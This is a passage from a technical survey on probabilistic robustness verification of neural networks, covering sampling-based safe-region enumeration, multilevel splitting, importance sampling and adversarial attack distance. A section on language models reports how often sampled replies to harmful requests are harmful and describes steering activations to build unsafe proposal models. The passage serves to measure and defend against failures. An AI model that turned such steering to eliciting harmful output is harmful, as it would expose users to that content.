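A measured p doesn't show where the failures are. The exact counter described earlier does, but it runs a slow verifier on every box. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the verifier with random sampling. Its program, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 points from each box. It records the box as safe if the network behaves safely at every point, and as unsafe if the network fails at every point. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tests each part with new draws. If a box is still mixed after 18 cuts, the program leaves it out of the result.

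The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that every box recorded as safe is at most 0.5% unsafe by volume. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 draws all miss the unsafe part is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 in 100 million. The proof multiplies this risk by the number of boxes in the result, but it should count every box tested, since each had a chance of being wrongly accepted. In the worst case, 18 rounds of cutting produce 524,287 boxes and a total risk of 1.3%. For a few thousand boxes, the risk is well below 0.1%.

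An exact counter checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned as safe for one network with two inputs. It found no failures in 250 of them, and failures in 0.031% of one remaining box and 0.0488% of the other.

| Network | Inputs | Safe share found by ε-ProVe | Reference value | Time for ε-ProVe | Time for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random network | 2 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 seconds | 234 minutes |
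| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 60.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 52.95% | 55.93% (sampled) | 75.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 26.9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The sampled values come from a million draws over the whole domain. For the aircraft network ACAS Xu 2.1, the sampled estimate of p is 0.75%, while the boxes leave 2.53% of the domain uncovered. Plain sampling is therefore faster and more accurate for estimating p alone. The boxes are useful for their locations, which can help, for instance, to retrain the network where it fails.

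The theorem also guarantees that the boxes cover a certain share of the safe region, but its conditions soon become impossible to meet as the number of inputs grows. At the 0.5% setting, the smallest permitted box must fill more than 0.5% of the domain, and the safe region must divide into boxes at least three times as wide as that smallest box in every direction. With five or more inputs, a box that wide doesn't fit in the domain. The high coverage for ACAS Xu and the navigation networks is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

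### RF-ProVe: fewer and larger boxes

ε-ProVe can return thousands of small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aim for fewer. Their program, RF-ProVe, looks for boxes in which the network's output has a chosen property, such as being unsafe:

1. Draw 20,000 points from the domain and record which ones have the property.
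2. Train many decision trees on random selections of these points. Each tree cuts the domain into boxes, with at most five cuts on the way to any box.
3. Take the boxes in which every training point has the property, and draw 1,379 new points from each. Keep the box only if all the new points have the property too.
4. Stop when the boxes together cover the desired share of the region, as estimated from another 10,000 points.

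The new draws in step 3 reduced the share of wrongly included points from about 3.5% to 0.3% on two of the three control tasks tested.

Each box that passes step 3 has at most 0.5% of its volume wrong, with 99.9% confidence for that box alone. The joint confidence for all boxes is lower, and raising it to 99.9% with 1,024 candidate boxes would take 2,761 draws per box, about twice as many.

The program also skips the new draws if a box already contains 1,379 training points. The guarantee doesn't hold for such a box, because the tree sets the box's edges to exclude training points that lack the property. Drawing new points for every box would fix this.

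The theorem's 0.5% limit on the wrong share of all boxes combined can also fail when boxes overlap, because its proof adds up their volumes as if they didn't. Suppose two boxes share a correct part of volume 0.995, and each has its own wrong part of volume 0.005. Each box is 0.5% wrong, but together they are about 1% wrong.

The target was 90% coverage on the hardest task, an aircraft control task called Dubinsrejoin. PREMAP is a slower method whose polytopes are certain to contain no wrong points.

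| Method | Boxes or polytopes | Coverage | Wrong share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before it reached the target. On an easier task, landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 12 seconds and RF-ProVe took 59, but RF-ProVe needed 42 boxes instead of 440.

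A separate test used artificial data with 2 to 30 inputs and a looser setting of 200 new draws per box. Coverage stayed above 75% and the wrong share stayed below 5%. These coverage figures are estimates. The coverage theorem would need more than 1.4 million training points for two inputs with five cuts per input, and 32 times as many for each additional input.

Marzari and colleagues leave out image classifiers because boxes of pixel values are hard to interpret. RF-ProVe would also struggle to find such boxes, because five cuts restrict at most five inputs. Suppose a classifier has 784 inputs between −1 and 1 and is wrong whenever their sum is more than 0, so that p = ½. Even in a box that fixes five inputs at their maximum, the classifier is wrong on only about 62% of points, so RF-ProVe would find no box to return.

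Imperfect boxes can still be useful for training. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train networks to mark the states from which a controller can stay safe. They use RF-ProVe's approach to look for boxes where the current network is wrong, check each point they draw from those boxes, and train on the confirmed errors. A formal verifier provides the final guarantee, so an inaccurate box only wastes some draws. For a robot arm with six state variables, the verified region covered 70% of the truly safe states, compared with 49% when an attack supplied the errors. For a pole balanced on a cart, the verified region was slightly smaller than with the attack, because boxes fit its curved boundaries poorly.

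### Certifying a network across its inputs

The methods so far examine one ball or one box-shaped domain. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) instead sample the centres of the balls, drawing images from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in use. For each image, they record the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. A separate program, the robustness oracle, supplies the distance.

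If no sampled image with confidence of at least κ has a distance below ρ, the theorem guarantees that the share of all images with such confidence that have a distance below ρ is less than ε/p_min. Here ε is a tolerance the user chooses, and the guarantee applies only if the share of images with confidence of at least κ is at least p_min. In the experiments, ε/p_min is 1% or 5%. The guarantee holds for all values of ρ and κ at once, with 99% confidence.

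The sample size doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because the theorem uses only the two numbers recorded for each image. These numbers place the image at a point in a plane, and the counterexamples for a given ρ and κ are the points in one corner of that plane. Such corners have a Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of 2, meaning they can pick out every subset of some set of two points but of no set of three. The formula uses this dimension instead of the input dimension. With ε = 0.0001, it gives 989,534 images. About 53,000 would be enough for a single pair of ρ and κ fixed in advance, so covering every pair takes about 19 times as many images.

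What the result means for an attacker depends on the oracle. Blohm and colleagues mostly use two:

- PGD, an attack that changes an image in many small steps, reports the nearest failure it finds. A nearer one may exist, so the certificate only covers failures that this attack would find.
- auto_LiRPA, a verification program, reports a distance within which it has proved that no failure exists. This gives a real safety statement, but it is slower, so they used only 31,635 images and a bound of 5%.

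The largest network tested with auto_LiRPA had about 1.7 million parameters and took about four hours. The largest tested with PGD had about 9.5 million parameters and took between 39 minutes and five hours, depending on how it was trained.

The theorem requires independent draws from the real distribution, and their supply is limited. Blohm and colleagues instead add random noise to held-out images. They prove that a weaker guarantee holds if the distribution changes only slightly. If Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a Λ of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%. A simple noise detector could tell the noisy images from real ones, so Λ is probably close to 1 here and the theorem gives no guarantee for real images.

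The experiments are more encouraging. Separate test images were consistent with the certified bounds in 211 of 230 runs. Of the 19 exceptions, 14 came from particular splits of the data. Without those splits, there were 5 exceptions in 180 runs, or 2.8%, compared with the intended 1%.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also averages over inputs. It replaces a compute-intensive sound certificate with an approximation that needs little compute, tuned to keep the rate of wrong approvals below a chosen limit. The limit holds for any change an attacker makes within the ball, but only on average over the original inputs.

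### The guarantees side by side

All the guarantees in the table are one-sided, meaning they give only an upper limit on the share of the input ball that the classifier gets wrong. The numbers are the settings from the experiments, except in the first row, which uses the corrected sample size for a limit of 0.01.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Error allowed | Confidence | What remains unchecked |
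|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold test of Huang and colleagues | Failure fraction p of one ball | Either verdict if p is between 0.005 and 0.01 | 99.9% per ball | Whether and where the ball contains failures |
| ε-ProVe | Wrong share of each box | 0.5% of the box | About 99.9% for all boxes together | The area outside the boxes, and rare failures inside them |
| RF-ProVe | Wrong share of each box | 0.5% of the box, possibly more for overlapping boxes combined | 99.9% for each box with new draws | All boxes jointly, and the true coverage |
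| Global certification by Blohm and colleagues | Share of confident inputs with a failure closer than ρ | 1% with PGD, 5% with auto_LiRPA | 99% for all ρ and κ together | Failures that PGD misses, and the gap between noisy and real images |

None of these settings would reveal a p of one in a million. Ruling out a p that large by plain sampling takes 6.9 million draws without a failure, or about ten hours per ball for ResNet50 at the measured speed.

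## Rare-event methods: estimating fractions too small for plain sampling

For p = 0.000001, plain sampling needs about 100 million draws to reach a relative error of 10%, and only about 100 of those draws fail. Rare-event methods often reach the same accuracy with far fewer runs of the network. But if they miss part of the failure region, their estimates can be far too low and still look precise.

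### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces a rare event with a sequence of common ones. Kahn and Harris described the method in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles get through a barrier. Webb and colleagues adapted a later version, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks.

The method needs a score that shows how close a point is to failing. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues use a margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right label. The margin is negative where the classifier is right and reaches 0 where it fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

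1. Draw N points uniformly from the ball and compute their margins.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the points, such as 10%, reach. If this level is above 0, use 0 instead.
3. Record the share of points that reach the level, and discard the rest.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N points again. Then move each copy by a random walk of M steps. At each step, the walk proposes a small random shift and accepts it only if the new point lies in the ball and still reaches the level.
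5. Compute the new margins and return to step 2, until the level is 0. The estimate of p is the product of all the recorded shares.

If the walk is long enough, it spreads the points evenly over the part of the ball above the current level. The next recorded share then estimates the probability that a point above this level is also above the next one. When a ball contains no failures, the levels never reach 0, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report an estimate of 0.

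In the square with the failing corner, for example, the classifier is wrong where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.99717, so the margin can be x₁ + x₂ − 1.99717. If a tenth of the points pass each level, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Smallest x₁ + x₂ allowed | Share of the square that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.106 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.717 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.911 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.972 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.991 | 0.00001 |
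| 6 | 1.997 | 0.000001 |

The product of the six shares is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the N points at each level were independent, the relative variance of the product would be about 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × N) = 54/N, so 5,400 points per level would give a relative error of 10%.

The random walks take most of the computation, because every step runs the network once. With M = 1,000, the five rounds of walking take 27 million runs, about a quarter of what plain sampling needs. The advantage grows quickly as p shrinks. For p = 10⁻¹², the same calculation gives about 120 million runs, compared with 100 trillion for plain sampling. The number of runs grows like the square of log(1/p), as long as the walks don't need to get longer.

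Splitting, unlike the volume algorithm for convex bodies, has no guarantee that its random walk spreads out in polynomial time, because the inputs where a network's margin exceeds a given level can form a region of any shape.

### Tests against formal verification

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that failures exist in 172 of 500 cases for this network and not in the other 328. With N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and a share of 10% per level, splitting gave a positive estimate in all 172 cases with failures and 0 in all 328 without. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no failure in 8 of the 172. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

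The two methods agreed where failures were common enough for plain sampling to be reliable. For the eight rarest cases, verification confirms that failures exist, but the estimates of p have no independent check.

Keeping 25% or 50% of the points at each level biased the estimates for rarer failures, but changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. Walks of about 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST digits, but CIFAR-10 images needed longer walks because they have four times as many input dimensions. For a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, a splitting run took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million plain samples.

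In these image tests, 30 repeated runs gave almost identical estimates, so the method is repeatable, but all 30 could share the same error. As in the first test, plain sampling could check only the larger values of p.

Another experiment compared splitting with a method by Wong and Kolter that can certify, for some images, that the ball contains no failures. The share of images certified is a lower bound on the share of balls without failures. The share for which splitting reports 0 is an upper bound, because splitting always reports 0 for a ball without failures but may also report 0 for a ball that has some. Webb and colleagues set the stopping threshold at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and tested 50 MNIST images as they trained a network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Certifying images against changes of up to 0.2 or 0.3 took too much memory, but splitting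 still worked and showed that robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws points from another distribution, called the proposal, that favours failures. It gives each draw a weight, which is the original density f at that point divided by the proposal's density g. The estimate is the total weight of the failing draws divided by the number of all draws. If the proposal can produce every failure, the estimate is correct on average, because

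p = ∫ f(x) dx = ∫ (f(x)/g(x)) g(x) dx,

where both integrals run over the failure region.

For the square with the failing corner, the proposal could be uniform on a small square of side 0.01 in the top right corner. This small square fills 0.000025 of the ball, so every draw has that weight. The failing triangle fills 4% of the small square. The expected estimate is therefore 0.04 × 0.000025 = 0.000001, and 2,400 draws are enough for a relative error of 10%.

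The ideal proposal is uniform on the failure region. Every draw would be a failure with weight exactly p, so one draw would give p. But computing that weight requires already knowing p.

The number of draws depends on how closely the actual proposal matches this ideal one. Let ℓ(x) be the ideal density divided by the proposal's density, and let D be the average of ln ℓ over random points of the failure region. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in 2018 that the required number of draws is roughly e^D. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give the precise statement for an estimate p̂ and any t > 0:

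- With e^(D+t) draws, the average of |p̂/p − 1| is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln ℓ > D + t/2).
- With e^(D−t) draws, the probability that p̂ is at least (1 − c)p is at most e^(−t/2) + P(ln ℓ ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − c), for any c between 0 and 1.

The second inequality means that an estimate from too few draws is usually too low. In plain sampling, ℓ is 1/p at every failure, so e^D is one million in the example. For the small corner square, ℓ and e^D are both 25. The first inequality is conservative here, since it requires 250,000 draws for an average relative error of 10%.

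In high dimensions, small mismatches in the proposal multiply. Suppose failure depends on one input coordinate, which the proposal handles perfectly, but the proposal also makes n other coordinates positive with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Each positive value then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6, and each negative value by 0.5/0.4. The product of these factors still averages 1, but its typical size shrinks as n grows.

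| Other inputs | Typical product of the factors | e^D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 784 | 0.00000014 | 8.9 million |
| 3,072 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

With 784 inputs, almost every draw has a negligible weight, so the estimate depends on a few draws with enormous weights and is far too low if the sample includes none of them. Even 8.9 million draws are too few for reliable results, because ln ℓ also varies between failures, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Allowing for two standard deviations raises the number needed to about 760 billion. Webb and colleagues chose splitting because importance sampling scales poorly with dimension.

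### A second failure region

Now add another failure region to the square, a smaller square of side 0.006 centred on (−0.5, −0.5). It fills 0.000009 of the ball, which raises p to 0.00001. Suppose also that the margin stays low until a point is almost inside this region. A ReLU network with large weights can produce such a steep edge.

If splitting begins with 10,000 points, a point lands in the second region in only about 9% of runs. In the other 91%, the first level discards everything outside the top right corner, and the walk's steps are too short to cross back. These runs all estimate p at about 0.000001, which is ten times too low. When a point does land in the second region, it counts as a ten-thousandth of the ball, so the estimate is about 0.0001, which is ten times too high. The average over many runs is still about right.

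Repeating the run 30 times would probably reveal the problem, since two or three estimates would be much higher than the rest. But if both regions were a thousand times smaller, there would be a 99.7% chance that all 30 runs would miss the second one. Their estimates would then be close to each other but ten times too low.

Importance sampling from the corner has the same problem. Its 2,400 draws never reach the second region, so the estimate is 0.000001 with an apparent error of 10%. A common safeguard, the defensive mixture, takes a fixed share of the draws from the original distribution. If this share is 10%, no weight exceeds 10 and the estimate is correct on average. But only about 240 of the 2,400 draws then come from the whole ball, and there is a 99.8% chance that they all miss the second region. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 90 million draws, nine times as many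 as plain sampling needs.

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe how some engineering methods repeatedly move a single proposal to the best sample so far, so it can settle on one type of failure and neglect the others. In one example, two inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the system fails above the curve x₂ = 5 − 0.7(x₁ − 0.1)². The most likely failures are near (−2.4, 0.7), but others near (2.6, 0.7) are almost as likely. A proposal that covers only the first group misses roughly a third of the failure probability. Helal and Elvira use several proposals at once and compute each sample's weight from the proposals' combined density.

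Since relative approximation is NP-hard, no polynomial-time rare-event method can avoid such errors for every ReLU network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems in polynomial time. In the sign construction, for example, the margin can approach 0 at the border between two orthants that both violate the formula. As the levels rise, the sample points can then collect at this border, even though neither orthant contains failures. If the network fails in only one of 2⁵⁰ orthants, a run that never reaches that orthant returns 0, as it would for a network without failures.

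### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the splitting estimate is unbiased if the margin has a continuous distribution and the points at each level are perfect random draws from the region above that level. Perfect draws would also help to find the second region in the example, because its share of the remaining area grows about tenfold with each level. After two levels, about 9 of 10,000 fresh points would lie in it. The random walk used in practice comes close to perfect draws only if it can move between the separate parts of the remaining area.

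A basic requirement of importance sampling is that the weights have finite variance. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) study normally distributed inputs and proposals that are mixtures of normal distributions. The variance depends on the integral of f²/g over the failure region, where f is the input density and g is the proposal density. For a standard normal input, f² shrinks like e^(−x²), while 1/g grows roughly like e^(x²/(2σ²)) if the proposal has variance σ². The integral is therefore finite if σ² is above ½ but can be infinite if σ² is smaller.

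The usual fitting method minimises D, which can make the proposal's variance too small. For the event that a standard normal input exceeds 4, the best-fitting proposal has σ² = 0.047, so the estimate has infinite variance. Lorek and colleagues prove that the estimate's variance is finite if every component of the proposal has more than half the variance of the inputs in every direction.

Lorek and colleagues tested this constraint on seven problems with 2 to 100 inputs, running each method 20 times per problem. Without the constraint, the first stage of their method returned zero or a non-finite number in at least 19 of the 20 runs on five of the problems. With it, every estimate was positive and finite. In another test with two failure regions, where a standard normal input is above 4 or below −4, the constrained method had an average error of about 0.4% after fitting and 100,000 final draws,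 compared with about 27% for plain sampling with 100,000 draws. They stress that a finite variance can still be large, and that their proposals may miss some failure regions.

The estimate can converge even when its weights have infinite variance. Beh and colleagues prove that, as p shrinks or the dimension grows, p̂/p converges to 1 exactly when ℓ, evaluated at a random failure, becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. For normal inputs and a failure region beyond a flat cut, the best-fitting normal proposal meets this condition as long as the number of draws grows, however slowly, and however quickly p shrinks. Yet the proposal's variance across the cut falls far below ½, so the weights have infinite variance. They conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once it has enough draws to work. They also show that the proposal must point almost exactly towards the cut,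 or D grows without limit.

In a bounded input ball, long tails are not an issue, and a defensive mixture keeps the weights bounded. For unbounded inputs, *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a heavy-tailed component to help the search reach distant failures, then gradually reduces its share as the rest of the proposal improves. The method also removes redundant components automatically. In the paper's tests, it was faster and more accurate than the standard version, which has neither feature, but the paper doesn't prove that it finds every failure region.

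Most of these methods learn the proposal from earlier samples, which adds another source of error. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) proves bounds that account for it. One part of the error shrinks like 1/√n for n final draws, and the other depends on how closely the learned density matches the target. If the earlier samples come from a random walk, the theorem assumes that the walk converges to its target at a geometric rate. When the walk almost never crosses between two failure regions, that rate is so slow that the bound is too loose to be informative at realistic sample sizes.

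Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, get stronger guarantees by assuming that a single most likely failure point dominates. The classical method shifts a normal distribution to this point, but they prove that its relative error grows in proportion to the fourth root of 1/noise as random noise in the system shrinks. Their new proposal distribution also follows the curve of the failure boundary, and its relative error falls as failures become rarer. They tested the methods on a simulation with 4,000 normally distributed inputs and failure probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³.

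The theorems assume that the quantity defining failure varies smoothly, but a ReLU network's output has kinks. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption of a single dominant point is hard to check in high dimensions. If that assumption is false, the classical method can have higher variance than plain sampling.

### Rare outputs of language models

Estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output is a similar problem, although the possible outputs are sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) rather than points in a ball.

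In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a benchmark with small models of one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random input text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens, and drew each token independently. The task is to estimate how often a model scores a chosen token highest as the next token. For each model and distribution, they selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, while the reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs. For the rarest tokens, those inputs contain only about four hits, so the reference values are uncertain by about 50%.

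The two importance sampling methods favour input tokens that raise the target's score. One treats the positions in the text as independent, and the other uses a random walk that can find combinations of tokens. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations just before the output instead of searching for inputs. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This produces n² artificial samples from n real ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

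In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and all three beat plain sampling. Importance sampling with independent positions did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. But importance sampling often returned 0, which their error measure can't handle, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone who needs such an estimate in practice doesn't have.

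In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark but scored the unadjusted estimates, with an error measure that allows zeros. They also added multilevel splitting that walks through the space of activations instead of texts. The methods made different kinds of errors for the rarest tokens.

| Method | Usual error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling over input texts | Often finds no suitable text and returns 0 |
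| QLD | Too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
| Splitting over activations | Close to the truth on average, with wide scatter between tokens |

When the measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. Splitting over activations also needs a formula for how activations normally vary, and Parulekar and Liu fit one that treats the activations' components as independent. They attribute some severe underestimates, mainly for hexadecimal text, to the formula's poor fit in the tails, which longer walks wouldn't correct.

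Estimating a probability doesn't always require finding an example of the event. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives the probability of that hash. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wu and others that calculates how activations vary in wide networks with random weights. It can outperform sampling without drawing any inputs, but its guarantees don't cover trained language models.

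Later studies hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled replies are harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely token at every step. When it instead sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests.

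For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Each harmful reply is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Every token contributes a factor to this weight, so long replies cause the same problem as high-dimensional inputs. To limit this problem, the proposal mixes the two models' probabilities for each token and returns to the original model after a set number of tokens. If the original model made up half the mixture for the first ten tokens, for example, no weight could exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

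The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. Angell and colleagues report that 500 draws are enough for probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. But at that probability, 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful reply on average, so they are a weak check on the estimate for any single request. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

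In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to unfinished replies. After every few tokens, their method groups the replies by the model's internal activations and gives each group about the same number of copies. Suppose 2 of 100 replies look likely to become harmful. The method replaces them with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and the other 98 with 50 copies that share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues every copy at random.

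New tokens from the original model already follow the correct distribution, so this doesn't require a walk like the one in Webb and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, and they report better efficiency than plain sampling on both small and large models. The same replies can also give an unbiased estimate if the user later changes the definition of harm. The variance is low if replies in the same group have similar chances of ending badly. If the early tokens don't help predict how a reply will end, copying replies gives little or no advantage over plain sampling.

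## What a small failure fraction says about an attacker

Even an exact failure fraction p doesn't show how close the nearest failure is. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one failure. In high dimensions, a failure region that random draws almost never hit can begin very near the centre of the ball.

### A flat boundary at a tenth of the radius

Take a round ball of radius r in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image. Suppose the classifier is wrong beyond a flat boundary at distance tr from the centre. The failure region is then a spherical cap, and the ratio of integrals given earlier for a single cut equals

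p = ½ I(1 − t²; (n + 1)/2, ½).

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software computes. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) gives the formula in this form.

| Distance to the boundary | Failure fraction p |
|---|---|
| 0.02r | 13% |
| 0.05r | 0.28% |
| 0.1r | 0.000000014 |
| 0.2r | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |

When the boundary is 0.1r from the center of the ball, plain Monte Carlo needs about 70 million draws on average to find one failure, but an attacker who knows the right direction only has to move a tenth of the way to the edge. Halving the distance to 0.05r makes the failure fraction p about 200,000 times larger.

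In n = 3,072 dimensions, a random point of the ball is nearly always close to the surface, but its distance from the centre is spread over all 3,072 directions. Along any one direction, the point is typically only about r/√n, or 0.018r, from the centre, so a flat boundary at 0.1r is about 5.5 times as far away. For a fixed failure fraction p, the distance to a flat boundary shrinks like 1/√n. If p is one in a million, the boundary is 0.086r from the centre in 3,072 dimensions and 0.012r in 150,528.

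*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) studies the same setting using a simple upper limit on p, similar to Lovász and Simonovits's. For t = 0.1, the limit is about one in 10 million, seven times the exact value.

In a cube, the attacker's advantage depends on how many pixels affect the classifier's decision. Suppose all pixels count equally and the classifier is wrong when the average change per pixel exceeds 0.058r. Then p is about 1.3 in 100 million, but an attacker can cause a failure by changing every pixel by 5.8% of the permitted amount. If the boundary depends on only one pixel, the same p puts the boundary almost at the edge of the cube. Huang and colleagues measured an average radius of 59.47 for ResNet18. If all pixels counted equally, a p of 0.01 at that radius would mean a failure only 1.4 pixel values away.

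Other failure regions can be even closer to the centre. The points within 99.4% of the radius fill only about one hundred-millionth of the round ball. A classifier could be wrong at all of them, except in a tiny area around the centre, and still have a smaller p than in the flat example. Conversely, if a classifier is wrong only in the outermost 0.1% of the radius, p is about 95% but the nearest failure is almost at the edge. Without assuming something about the shape of the failure region, p sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on how far an attacker must move.

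### How well the flat model fits real networks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the flat model with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal number with standard deviation σ to each pixel. Let Φ(z), with inverse Φ⁻¹, be the probability that a standard normal number is at most z. If a flat boundary puts a share p of noisy images on the wrong side, it lies exactly σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) from the clean image. With p = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise typically has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

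For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest failure with PGD, an attack that moves in many small steps. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the flat model's prediction. The largest departure came from a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), whose failures were farther away than predicted.

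One of their examples shows that the prediction can overstate the distance to the nearest error. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The flat model predicts such an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

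The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a guarantee for the noisy images, though not for the clean one. If a share p of noisy images fail (with p below ½), at least half of all noisy images lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) of a failure. This holds for every classifier, and the median distance to a failure is largest when the boundary is flat. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had found the same pattern for inputs on a high-dimensional sphere.

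Other theorems concern whether failures near typical inputs are avoidable at all. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews one by Shafahi and colleagues. It applies to a class of inputs in the unit cube with probability density at most U, if the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. A random input from the class is then either mislabelled or within distance ε of a failure with probability at least

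1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If U = 1 and ε = 2, the theorem implies that at most 3 inputs in 10 million have no failure within distance 2. In 3,072 dimensions, a change of that length is only about 0.036 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. But U can be far larger for real images. If the images in a class use only half of each pixel's range, U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem gives no information at this distance.

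### Average case or worst case

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case robustness is too strict when nobody is attacking the system. Some inputs close to an example are very unlikely to occur, so a failure there may be acceptable. They propose drawing pairs of inputs from the distribution the network receives in use. For pairs within distance δ of each other, the outputs should differ by at most k times as much as the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε.

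We can also infer little about the rest of the ball from the distance to the nearest failure. In the flat example, the largest failure-free ball around the centre has radius 0.1r and fills only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the input ball, although the classifier is right almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues make this point about high dimensions in general. They add that real networks have very small failure-free balls, and that enlarging them usually greatly reduces accuracy.

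Huang and colleagues write that many safety standards specify a maximum failure rate, and give autonomous robots and self-driving cars as examples. Webb and colleagues write that the distance to the nearest failure doesn't show how common failures are.

Training for worst-case robustness can also require arbitrarily many examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for some classes of problems, a network can learn to be right on all but a tiny share of perturbations using no more examples than ordinary training needs.

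Attackers don't draw inputs at random, which is the main objection to relying on p. PGD moves the input in the direction that raises the wrong label's score fastest. For a linear classifier, that direction leads straight to the decision boundary, so the rarity of failures doesn't protect against PGD.

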